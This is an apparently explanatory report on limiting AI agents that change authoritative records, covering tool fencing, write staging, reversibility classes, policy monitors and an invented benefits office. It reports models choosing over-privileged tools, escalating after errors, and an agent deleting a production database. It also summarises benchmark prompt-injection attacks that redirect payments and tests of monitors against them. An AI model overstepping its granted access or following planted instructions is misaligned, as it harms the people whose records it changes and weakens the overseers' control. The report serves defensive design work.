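# Tool fencing and write staging for AI agents that change authoritative records

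## What tool fencing and write staging are

Tool fencing and write staging limit the harm that an AI agent can do when it can change an organisation's records. Tool fencing restricts the targets or values that a tool accepts while leaving the tool available to the agent. Write staging holds the agent's change as a draft, outside the authoritative record, until a separate step makes it final. Both matter most for records that other people rely on without checking, such as a benefits case file, an accounting ledger or a customer database.

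### Agents, tool calls and commits

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Its working definition is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. A language model only produces text, so to act it produces a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with stated arguments. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function. Many organisations connect their agents to these functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard.

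Suppose a city benefits office has an agent that handles 1,000 record changes a week, with 800 to addresses and case notes and 200 to bank details and award amounts. A claimant writes in to say that she has changed banks. The agent reads the letter and calls a function named `update_record`, with her claimant number, the field "bank account" and the new account number as arguments. The office's claims database is the system of record, meaning the database or file that an organisation treats as authoritative. If the database and the letter disagree, the office pays into the account listed in the database.

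The change takes effect at the commit, a term from database engineering. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either commits, so that all its effects stand, or aborts, so that none do. After a commit, only another transaction can alter those effects. For example, if someone was underpaid, a second payment corrects the error, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. For an agent's work, the commit is the step that makes a draft part of the authoritative record or carries out its effect in the outside world, such as sending money.

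### Why a wrong write does more damage than a wrong answer

DAPLab, a data systems laboratory at Columbia University, illustrates the difference with taxes. If an agent reads financial records and estimates revenue incorrectly, the result is a wrong answer. An agent that files the taxes overwrites earlier filings and submits legally binding documents, so the same mistake can lead to a penalty or a lawsuit.

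Suppose the agent in the benefits office example swaps two digits of the claimant's account number. If a caseworker had only asked the agent for the number, she might have checked the reply against the letter and caught the error. But if the agent writes the wrong number into the database, it stays there, and the payment system copies it overnight. The next clerk who opens the file assumes the number is correct because it is in the system of record. The mistake may well go unnoticed until the claimant reports that her money has not arrived.

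Part of the problem is that an agent may act on an outdated record that a person would question. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, 2026), by two engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a hypothetical pricing agent whose data source still lists yesterday's price of $49.99 after a rise to $59.99. A sales representative might remember the change and check. The agent quotes the old price, the customer buys, and the company loses $10 on every unit. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran add that agents spread such errors at machine speed.

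When an error is discovered late, correcting the original record is also only a small part of the repair. Correcting the account number in the benefits database is quick, but finding every payment, letter and copied file that used the wrong one takes much more work. Gray discussed an early proposal for databases that would record which transactions had relied on which data, so that a correction could be applied to everything the error had affected. The bookkeeping and the expected poor performance put most engineers off, and one analysis found that the dependency information grows exponentially.

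The frequency of such steps is harder to establish. DAPLab lists incidents, including one in which a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, but the list doesn't show how often they happen. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its own traffic and estimated that 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, were irreversible. It also found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, which all came from one provider's customers, and almost half were for software engineering. An agent whose whole job is to update case files would presumably make consequential writes far more often.

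### Five levels of agency

This report takes the terms "tool fencing" and "write staging" from *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026). Safin and Balta work at fortiss, a Bavarian research institute for software, and wrote for regulated organisations, especially public authorities. They start from a distinction between autonomy, which is how much an agent does without human involvement, and agency, which is what the agent can perceive and affect. An agent with few tools and no supervisor has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with powerful tools that acts only on a person's explicit command has low autonomy and high agency.

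They divide each dimension into five levels. The autonomy levels, adapted from Feng and colleagues, describe the human's role, from an operator who commands every sub-task to an observer who monitors and can intervene. They devised the agency levels themselves, and each level normally includes the powers of those below it.

| Level of agency | What the agent can do | In the invented benefits office |
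|---|---|---|
| 1. Model only | Reason, draft and summarise from text that someone supplies | Summarises a letter that a caseworker pastes in |
| 2. Internal | Use safe local tools with no access to external systems | Flags a missing date on a form |
| 3. Read-only | Read external sources without changing them | Looks up the claimant's current address |
| 4. Reversible writes | Make external writes that are cheap to roll back, such as drafts, pending records and editable fields | Enters a pending note that a caseworker can amend |
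| 5. Committed writes | Make external writes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions, updates to authoritative records and payments | Changes the account that the next payment run will use |

The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most for records. Safin and Balta's examples are a pending case note, which a caseworker can amend before submission, and a completed filing, which takes a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse. Each may be a single tool call of similar length, but the filing is harder to reverse. The wording of the levels leaves some overlap, since a client's address is both an "editable field" and part of an authoritative record. A designer has to settle such cases by asking what would happen before anyone corrected the entry.

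Safin and Balta insist that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A caseworker's approval may make a wrong account number less likely, and it settles who answers for the error, but if she approves the wrong number, the money is as hard to recover as if the agent had acted alone. A draft is easy to discard even if nobody has looked at it.

As an agent's autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct it, so Safin and Balta argue that its agency has to shrink to what the model can handle reliably. They consider an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to a dashboard workable even with almost no supervision, because it cannot alter any record. An agent that files contracts and writes to authoritative records without sign-off faces the highest barriers. Between these positions, a designer may be able to allow more autonomy by using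 fencing and staging to lower the agent's agency.

### Provisioning, fencing and staging one tool

Safin and Balta name six design tactics, three of which adjust autonomy. A checkpoint is a pause for a human at a set step, whatever the quality of the agent's work. Escalation is a pause that the agent itself starts, for instance when its confidence is low. Multi-agent delegation passes a sub-task to a second agent instead of a person. The other three tactics adjust agency, and the `update_record` tool of the invented benefits office can illustrate all three.

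Tool provisioning determines whether the agent has the tool. Without `update_record`, the agent can still read files and suggest changes, but a clerk has to enter them. The same model can therefore operate at level 3 in one office and level 5 in another.

With tool fencing, the office lets the agent keep a tool but limits what the tool accepts. Safin and Balta distinguish two forms. Resource-level fencing restricts the targets, so that `update_record` works only on case files in the agent's own queue. Parameter-level fencing restricts the values, so that the tool accepts only the four kinds of change the office has assigned to the agent and refuses a call that would alter a date of birth or any other field that only people may fill in. The tool's own validation code checks each call and rejects a bad one before it changes anything. This check does not rely on the model following instructions,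 so it holds even when a misleading document has led the model to attempt a forbidden change. It covers only calls that pass through it, and an agent that also holds a password to the database can bypass it. The office therefore needs a mediated path, which is a route to the record on which every write passes through the fence and the staging layer.

Under write staging, the tool accepts the call and stores the new account number as a pending change, while the payment run keeps using the old one. A second step, the commit, moves the new number into the record. If the pending change is wrong, the office can discard it without altering the record. In Safin and Balta's terms, staging turns a level 5 write into a level 4 write while the change is pending. Staging is simplest where the database already supports a separate proposal and commit. Elsewhere, the office can build a staging layer outside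 the database and have a person start each commit, though this adds delay.

Provisioning doesn't prevent the swapped-digit error, because the office wants the agent to change bank details. The fence lets the call through if the wrong number is still a valid account number and the case is in the agent's queue. Staging holds the change as a draft, which gives someone time to notice the error, but it doesn't detect errors itself. If the draft commits after an hour without review, the error is only delayed. When a call targets a case outside the queue, the fence works better than staging because it blocks the call without relying on a reviewer to notice.

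Safin and Balta are not entirely consistent about the boundary between provisioning and fencing. They define resource-level fencing as a limit on a tool's targets, but later, when comparing the tactics, they assign the choice of targets to provisioning. In a simpler and more useful division, provisioning determines which tools the agent has and fencing determines what each tool accepts.

### The two worked deployments

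The first of Safin and Balta's two worked examples is a public-sector organisation that receives a stream of PDFs, emails and receipts. Its agent classifies each item, summarises it and emails it to the responsible unit. The organisation already had a document management system with an interface for other software. The designers fenced the agent's access to this system, letting it read case records and metadata but not write anything outside classification and dispatch. They added two more tools, one to extract text from documents and one to send the emails.

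Safin and Balta considered write staging but left it out because they classed the email as a reversible write, at level 4, and because every email went to a person who could catch an error. Anthropic, however, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Safin and Balta add that staging would have been warranted if the agent had written directly to an authoritative case record.

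The argument depends heavily on those recipients. At first a domain expert was to approve each dispatch, but as the classifier improved, the designers dropped this step from the production system and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. If the classifier misjudged an item with high confidence, no one would see it until it arrived in the wrong inbox. Safin and Balta give neither the error rate nor the confidence threshold, so it is unknown how many errors the recipients had to catch or how many they caught.

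Their second example matches applicants to public funding programmes. An agent translates each programme's eligibility criteria into executable rules and writes them to a database without a human approving each one. The designers used fencing to confine the generated rules to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to external systems. Applicants check a profile of their project before the search begins, and the system tells them when it cannot determine their eligibility. Safin and Balta rate the rule-writing at level 4, yet their closing comparison describes the challenge as "the risk of irreversible rule generation". The inconsistency is understandable, because a wrong rule can be edited but may already have turned away applicants who never come back.

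Neither deployment uses write staging, so the paper has no worked example of it, and it reports no measurements. Safin and Balta propose a vocabulary and a way of reasoning about designs. Their curves of equally workable combinations are a sketch with no formal relationship behind them, and they leave empirical validation to future work. Logic supports their case for fencing to a fair degree, since a check in the tool's code works regardless of the model. Whether staging prevents harm depends on what happens to the drafts, and evidence on that has to come from other sources.

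### Older roots and similar names

Most of these ideas are older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, primarily to limit the damage from an accident or error. Provisioning and fencing apply that principle to an agent. Their requirement that a system check every access to every object is an early form of the mediated path. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended locks that need two keys held by different people, so that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to open them, citing bank safe-deposit boxes as an example. A staged write works the same way when the agent can only propose a change and only someone else can commit it.

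The commit comes from databases, though Gray traced part of its logic further back, to bookkeepers who never altered the books but annotated an error and made a new compensating entry. He also distinguished "real" actions, such as a cash dispenser paying out, which no system can undo. By 1987 David Clark and David Wilson were arguing that computer security had favoured the military's interest in secrecy over the commercial need for correct records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their remedy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. These would still be a reasonable specification for the benefits office.

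Some similar terms have different meanings. In distributed computing, a "fencing token" is a number that a program receives with a lock on a shared resource. In an example from the software company Hazelcast's documentation, one program takes the lock, stalls and loses it to a second program. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the resource rejects its outdated token. Hazelcast refers readers to Kleppmann's *How to do distributed locking* (2016) for the idea. The token blocks programs that have lost the lock, but it doesn't restrict which fields or values a program may change. *ToolFence* (2026) is closer to tool fencing. It describes a system that authorises an agent's calls individually, so it can allow one transfer to a named account but block a repeat of that transfer or a transfer to a different recipient. "Commit" also has two meanings. Gray used it for the moment a change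 becomes final, whereas *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sorts tools into "read", "write" and "commit", and uses "commit" for tools whose effects are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's own scope, such as a tool that publishes content to every store.

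## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Before an organisation decides which writes to stage, it needs to know what it could recover if each one went wrong. It starts by listing everything the agent can do. An MCP server returns the names and arguments of its tools on request, but these describe only the call. The designer also has to find out which programs read the changed record after the call and how soon, whether the database keeps the old value, and whether the agent's own account is allowed to restore it. A tool that can do several things needs an entry for each.

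*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists twelve classes of agent action, from reading a file to creating further agents. Case notes count as reversible, while moving funds and filing a report with a regulator count as irreversible. Several agents together may be able to do something that none of them could do alone, so the framework tests such combinations on the system as a whole.

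### The five Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4, that can apply to any agent's tools, and suggests a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery is possible | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes, so there is nothing to recover | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can be put back | Act, then notify someone |
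| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone |

R1 is the demanding class because exact restoration has three conditions. The system must hold a full record of the earlier state. The actor must already have the right to write that state back without another person's help. And nobody outside must have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log of old addresses meets the first condition, but it is of little use to an agent if only an administrator can write to the address table. If a stranger has already received a letter sent to the wrong address, the third condition fails even when the log is complete.

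The class describes the effects of a call that does exactly what the agent requested. It doesn't account for tool malfunctions or indicate how often the agent makes mistakes. If a call has several effects, the one hardest to undo sets the class. A call that the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4.

### Eight tools in the invented benefits office

Suppose the invented benefits office splits its broad `update_record` tool into narrower ones and gives its agent eight tools in all. A designer might classify them as follows.

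| Tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_case` | R0 | It opens a file and changes nothing |
| `search_documents` | R0 | It searches only the office's own archive, so the search terms stay inside |
| `add_note` | R1 | The file keeps old versions, the agent may withdraw its own notes, and claimants can't see them |
| `update_address` | R1 | The database keeps the old address, the agent may restore it, and the change triggers no letter |
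| `update_bank_details` | R3 | After the next payment run, the office needs a bank or the recipient to return the money |
| `change_award` | R3 | After an overpayment, the office has to issue a new decision and reclaim money from the claimant |
| `send_letter` | R4 | The recipient can't unread it |
| `run_sql` | R4 | It runs any database command, including one that deletes records with no backup |

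On this list, the 800 weekly changes to addresses and notes fall into R1, and the 200 changes to bank details and awards fall into R3. The R1 entries depend on facts about the office that could easily change. For example, if the office starts letting claimants read their notes online, a note that a claimant has opened will no longer meet the third condition.

R3 is the safer class for changes to bank details. Such a change looks like R1 because the agent could restore the old account number exactly until the overnight payment run, but the office has to choose the class before the call, when it doesn't know whether anyone will spot an error in time.

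Address changes would be harder to class if the office automatically posted a confirmation to each new address. Waghmare and Sufi always class intended disclosure as R4, but they ignore incidental notifications when classing the underlying change, so the tool would stay in R1. A cautious reviewer could reasonably choose R4, since the confirmation would tell whoever lives at a wrong address that a named person claims benefits. Waghmare and Sufi accept that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

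### How arguments change the class

Each tool has a base class, set by the broadest thing it can do. Rules can move a call into a lower class based on its arguments. The classifier tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. A call with a missing argument normally keeps the base class. For example, if `send_letter` has a preview option that only returns the text, a rule can put calls with that option in R0.

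A rule that lowers the class should cover only a narrow form that the designer knows is harmless. Waghmare and Sufi reject a rule that lowers every `run_sql` command beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, because such a command can call functions that do more than read. The office could instead check a few fixed queries, such as a count of open cases by district, put those in R0, and leave everything else in R4. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of its argument rules, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules. The checks therefore confirm that the software follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are right.

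An organisation can also lower a call's class by saving the earlier state before each call. It has to declare what it saves, how it would restore it and how long it keeps the copy. If the save fails, the call returns to its original class. A saved copy of a case file can't justify a lower class for a payment or a disclosure. In Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments, restoring a saved copy sometimes erased a colleague's later work.

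### Whether an email can be taken back

Safin and Balta class their agent's emails as reversible, but Anthropic takes the opposite view of emails to customers. Other researchers are also divided. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats an outbound message as an external effect with a recoverability score of zero.

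Part of the disagreement is about the recipient. Safin and Balta's agent wrote only to units of its own organisation, where forwarding a stray item takes little effort. The same email still isn't R1 under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because the agent can't correct the mistake without a colleague's help. It is R2 if colleagues reliably forward stray items and R3 if someone has to chase them.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on what went wrong. Suppose the invented benefits office sends a claimant the wrong appointment date. A second letter fixes this at a small, known cost, as Zhai, Li and Wang's class implies. If the first letter instead tells a former partner about the claimant's disability award, a correction can't undo the disclosure. Even in Safin and Balta's deployment, forwarding wouldn't help if the attachment held a medical report that the first unit had no right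 to read.

Safin and Balta's classification is defensible for routine internal post but a poor label for email in general. Because an office can't know in advance which of these mistakes an agent will make, `send_letter` belongs in R4 unless the office has restricted it to letters that contain nothing private.

### How far to trust a label

Waghmare and Sufi also built a registry that gives a draft class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It puts 333 tools (62%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. The classes are judgements drafted with AI assistance, and nobody has measured how the tools behave in use.

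To check the drafts, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, holding back two for lack of evidence. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author of the registry paper and because an AI system proposed the ratings for 139 of the tools, which Sufi then approved in a batch. The AI system also made mistakes, such as rating a browser search tool R0 even though the tool could write its results to a file.

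The disagreement was mostly in the middle of the scale. Sufi agreed with the registry's label for 58 of the 68 rated tools in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in R1, R2 or R3. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi kept one in that class. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, although these make up only 9% of the registry, so agreement across the whole registry would be higher than the roughly half found in the sample. It would be about 74% if the agreement within each class held for the tools that Sufi didn't review. But an office most needs help with the middle classes, where the labels were least stable, because it can usually see for itself that an action like reading a file is harmless.

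The differences came partly from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on the deployment, so a label that was right at one organisation may be wrong at another. The written reason for a label is more useful than the label because the office can check it. For example, "R1, because the agent's account may restore old addresses" stops being true when an administrator removes that right.

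Labels that come with the tools are weaker still. MCP lets a server attach four hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it reaches outside entities. A tool with no hints is treated as the worst case on all four. According to the project's own account of the hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. Software that connects to a server must therefore treat the hints as untrusted unless it trusts the server, and the protocol does not enforce the hints. Five proposals for new hints or related features were open in March 2026, but *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no change to the existing four in the July revision.

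None of the four hints describes how to undo a call. Waghmare and Sufi translated them into classes as well as they could. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches outside systems became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 got a different class from the one in the registry. The class based on hints was stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33. All 13 comparable R2 tools differed, because the hints can't express compensation.

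The lenient cases are the more worrying ones. If a person had to approve any action classed R2 or higher, relying on the hints would have let through 20 tools that needed approval under the registry. Servers marked ten of those tools read-only, but the registry classed them as R4. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the registry, which is still a draft. An office that connects its agent to outside servers could sensibly let a hint raise a tool's class but never lower it.

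### Scores and ratios

Some researchers score reversibility with a number instead of sorting actions into classes. POLAR is a gate that scores each proposed call from 0 to 1 by looking for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. A human curator first records how each tool's effects can be undone. An exact inverse scores the curator's confidence in that record, with no discount, as does a change that can be undone under a stated condition if that condition holds. Compensation scores the confidence multiplied by one minus the expected loss. Using up something irreplaceable or causing an external effect scores zero. The lowest-scoring step sets the score for the whole sequence, and the gate refuses anything below 0.80.

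Suppose the curator in the invented benefits office is 95% confident that restoring the old account and recalling the payment would offset a wrong bank change. If the expected loss is 10%, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and the call goes ahead. If the expected loss is 20%, the score is 0.76 and the gate blocks the call. The score depends on two estimates made by someone in the office, although it looks more precise than R3.

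Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail the gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

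The airline gains may not come from the scoring. Kang and colleagues ran a version restricted to exact inverses, which the airline's tools didn't have, so it refused nearly every change. Yet it gained 0.087 over its baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full gate. They state that the score measures recoverability as the curator recorded it, not safety or whether the user authorised the action. In the benefits office, such a gate would refuse every letter, including those the law requires.

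Zhai, Li and Wang sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, reversible ones, compensable ones and irreversible ones. They define an agent's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools in the first two classes. The benefits office has four such tools out of eight, a ratio of 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that if the user changed her mind, at least half of such an agent's actions would cause a loss that no planning can avoid. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. In the office, 800 of the 1,000 weekly changes go through two reversible tools, so counting calls is more informative than counting tools. Their broader point is sound, though, because a more capable model still can't unsend a letter. The office can reduce the loss from a late correction only by changing the tools or postponing the irreversible step.

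### What grading changed in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested their classes on 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. They replayed each log and counted the approval points, where the agent would have had to wait for a person to accept or reject an action. In 949 runs, the benchmark had planted hostile instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the successes to a particular action.

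| Policy | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |

In the full result, the graded policy stopped 11 more attack actions with nine more approval points, but all 11 depended on session tracking. Once the agent has read data, the tracker raises any call that could carry data out, including a web request, to R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reads, the graded policy stopped 18 attack actions and asked for approval 1,891 times, almost the same as asking before every write. The replay therefore supports tracking what an agent has read more than it supports the five classes.

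It also covers only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. No person answered any of the requests, and a real refusal might have changed the rest of the run, so the replay can't show how much harm the policy would have prevented.

Grading would save more work where many writes are restorable. In the benefits office, a gate that requires approval only from R2 upwards would send 200 changes a week to a person, compared with 1,000 if every write required approval. That saving depends entirely on the 800 R1 labels being correct, and Sufi's review overturned 30 of 31 drafts in that class. The office should test the two R1 tools first, by having the agent's own account restore an old address and withdraw a note.

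### Why severity needs a separate score

Sorting an agent's actions only by whether they can be undone would let some harmful actions through and stop some harmless ones. For example, a note that wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud is R1 because the agent can withdraw it, but if a caseworker reads it first and suspends the payments, the claimant may miss her rent. A letter about new opening hours is R4 because it can't be recalled once sent, yet it is very unlikely to hurt anyone.

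Awards have the same problem. The office might reasonably move cuts from R3 to R2, because it can correct a wrong cut with a back payment of known size, whereas correcting a wrong increase means reclaiming money the claimant may have spent. But the agent would then need less permission to cut an award than to raise it, although a wrong cut probably does the person more harm. This is a good reason to leave both cuts and increases in R3.

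*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that rates reversibility and impact separately. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) looks at three properties of an action: whether the earlier state can be restored, whether the effect reaches other people or shared data, and whether it gives someone lasting access. Checking these properties helps most with a tool like `run_sql`, where deleting one record and deleting every record are both R4. Calls in the same class can also involve different amounts of money. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which treats an agent's actions as insurable risks, refunds of $5,000 and $50,000 belong to the same class but require different reserves.

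For the invented office, a three-step severity score would probably be enough. Changes that affect one case and no payment could score low, and changes of up to $100 a month for one claimant could score medium. Larger amounts, accusations and anything that affects several cases would score high. Any high-scoring write would go to a person, even if it was R1, so the fraud note would wait for a caseworker while an ordinary note went straight through. More steps would separate the cases better, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that a classification that is too fine becomes a maintenance burden.

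## Restricting tools, targets and values

Once the invented benefits office has sorted its tools, it can decide how to restrict the risky ones. The bluntest way is to withhold a tool. The office can restrict the tool more finely by fencing its targets or values, and a fence can also limit the order and number of calls and their total amount. Finer restrictions can catch more errors, but the checking software then needs more information about the case.

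### From withholding a tool to capping totals

The obvious tool to withhold is `run_sql`, because without it the agent can't delete a table, whatever instructions a letter contains. But withholding a tool works only if no remaining tool can produce the same result. If the office took away `update_bank_details` and left `run_sql`, the agent could still change every account number in the database. Safin and Balta make the converse point that an extra tool increases an agent's agency only if it lets the agent accomplish something new.

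Withholding tools also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool that the agent needs. *ToolFence* sorts the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark by whether they require a tool that the user's task doesn't. In the banking tasks, 42 of the 144 combinations of task and attack require no extra tool. In those cases, the attacker only has to change an argument, such as the recipient of a payment.

The next step is to limit the agent to cases in its own queue, so that it can't alter a stranger's file after misreading a claimant number. This is much tighter than giving the agent the same access as the clerk it works for, who may be able to open thousands of files, but it still doesn't prevent the swapped digits.

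Some limits on targets depend on facts the agent can't see. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a planning document that only human resources staff and managers may read, but neither its name nor the tool's reply shows this. Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky cases of this kind, and each of the five models they tested broke the hidden rule in at least 54 of them.

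Software that checks the calls needs those facts too. A checker that looked only at the content agreed with human reviewers 68.8% of the time. Wu and Gong's checker, which could also consult records of who may see which document, agreed with them 93.0% of the time. They call these conditions favourable because they supplied the records with the test cases. Even so, the office's fence should look up the queue in the database itself instead of relying on what the agent reports.

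Rules can also limit the values an agent uses. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an Amazon Web Services engineer who works on policies for agents, gives a rule that lets a refund agent issue a refund only if the amount is below 500. The rule stops a refund of 5,000 regardless of what the model has read, but it allows a refund of 499 to a customer who is owed nothing.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found the same kind of gap in an experiment with a monitor that checked calls against a fixed policy. Two of 156 attacks succeeded with one model and 12 of 156 with a larger one. All 14 successes came from the same task, in which the attacker falsified the content of an action that the policy allowed.

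A range like Brooker's is of little use for account numbers, because a wrong number is neither too high nor too low. The office has to compare the number with its source, the claimant's letter.

Limits on sequence, number and total amount require the checking software to keep a record of earlier calls. Brooker wants a policy that allows one refund per order and never more than the purchase price, but the rule he gives checks only the amount of each call. It would allow ten refunds of 499 on the same order.

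*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a monitor can apply such limits. The monitor tracks the current state and computes the state the proposed call would produce. If the new state would break the policy, the monitor blocks the call and keeps the old state. Suppose a shop caps refunds at $5,000 a day and its agent has already paid out $4,800. The monitor would block a $300 refund, which would bring the total to $5,100, but would allow a $200 refund and update the total.

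The same approach works for rules about the order of calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that records which events depended on which earlier ones and checks each call against that history. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes another way to turn written policies into checks, reports that a related system, FORGE, raised the share of successful trials on six airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98%. FORGE's developers selected those six tasks, so the gain may well be smaller on others.

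Limits on the order or number of changes still allow a wrong change that comes at the permitted point and within the quota, but they cap the damage. If the office allows 40 changes to bank details a day, a faulty agent can propose at most 40 wrong ones before the next morning.

### Where the check runs

The office can check a call in four places, and a write can get past each of them in a different way.

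| Place | What it can check | How a bad write gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own code | The arguments and anything the application knows about the case | Another tool or program writes to the same record |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | The tool, the arguments, the agent's identity and, if it keeps a history, earlier calls | The agent reaches the database by another route, or the tool does more than its arguments show |
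| The credential | Which systems and operations the agent's login permits | The agent obtains a stronger login |
| The database role | Which tables, columns or rows that login may change | The write is within the role's rights but wrong for the task |

A gateway is a convenient place for rules that cover several tools, such as a daily cap. In Brooker's design, the agent's environment blocks all network traffic except to the gateway. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* can add the credential to an approved web request, so the agent doesn't need to hold the credential.

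The database role is the coarsest of the four but the hardest to avoid, since it applies to every program that uses the login. The office could let the agent's role write to the account-number column but not the date-of-birth column. The role can't be used to check whether a new account number matches a letter, so that check belongs in the tool's code. It makes sense to set restrictions in several places because a mistake in one doesn't disable the others, though a stray password can still defeat all of them.

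A check works only if it can detect what a call will do. In *ActPlane* (2026), operating-system checks detected 77.2% of policy violations. Three methods that examined the tool call (a language-model filter, pattern matching and data-flow tracking) detected 34–40%. The comparison somewhat favours the operating-system checks, because all 38 rules tested came from a set that an operating system can enforce.

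Checks on tool calls are least reliable for tools like `run_sql`, because a pattern that blocks one form of a command may miss another form with the same effect. By contrast, `update_address` takes a case number and an address, so the call itself contains most of the information a check needs.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

If the office relied on an instruction telling the model to change bank details only for cases in its queue, no software would compare the model's call with that instruction before the function ran. The model would receive the instruction as text, along with the claimant's letter and the rest of its input, and all of that text would influence the call. If the model missed the rule, or treated the case as an exception because of something in a letter, the write would still go ahead.

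*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests guidance and enforcement separately in a customer-service setting. The company's policy requires the agent to offer remedies in a set order. In the guidance version, the model can read the policy, but the software doesn't enforce the order. In the enforced version, a gateway blocks a refund that comes too early. In the most common remaining failure, models described an offer to the customer without calling the tool that records it. A sequence rule relies on recorded events, so it can't account for an offer made only in the conversation.

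Instructions are still worth writing because an agent given the rules makes fewer calls that the fence has to refuse. Brooker says careful prompting improves success rates and lowers costs, but he considers it insufficient for safety because the flexibility that makes an agent useful also makes its behaviour hard to guarantee.

### Models that choose more power than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether capable models would pick the least powerful tool for a job without being forced to. They used eleven models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it, but three had more power than the task required. They counted how often a model used a more powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones.

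Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Newer models may do better. But training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't seem to be enough. Such training cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful behaviour on another benchmark from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

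Tool failures made the problem worse. Yang and colleagues had the ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks. It switched to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models with a label on each tool showing its privilege. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The usual personnel tool is labelled "write, cost 3/10", and a tool that edits the database directly, skipping the usual checks, is labelled "administer, cost 8/10". The researchers also tried instructing agents to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The labels alone reduced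 over-privileged tool selection most in Qwen3.5-397B.

| What Qwen3.5-397B received | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
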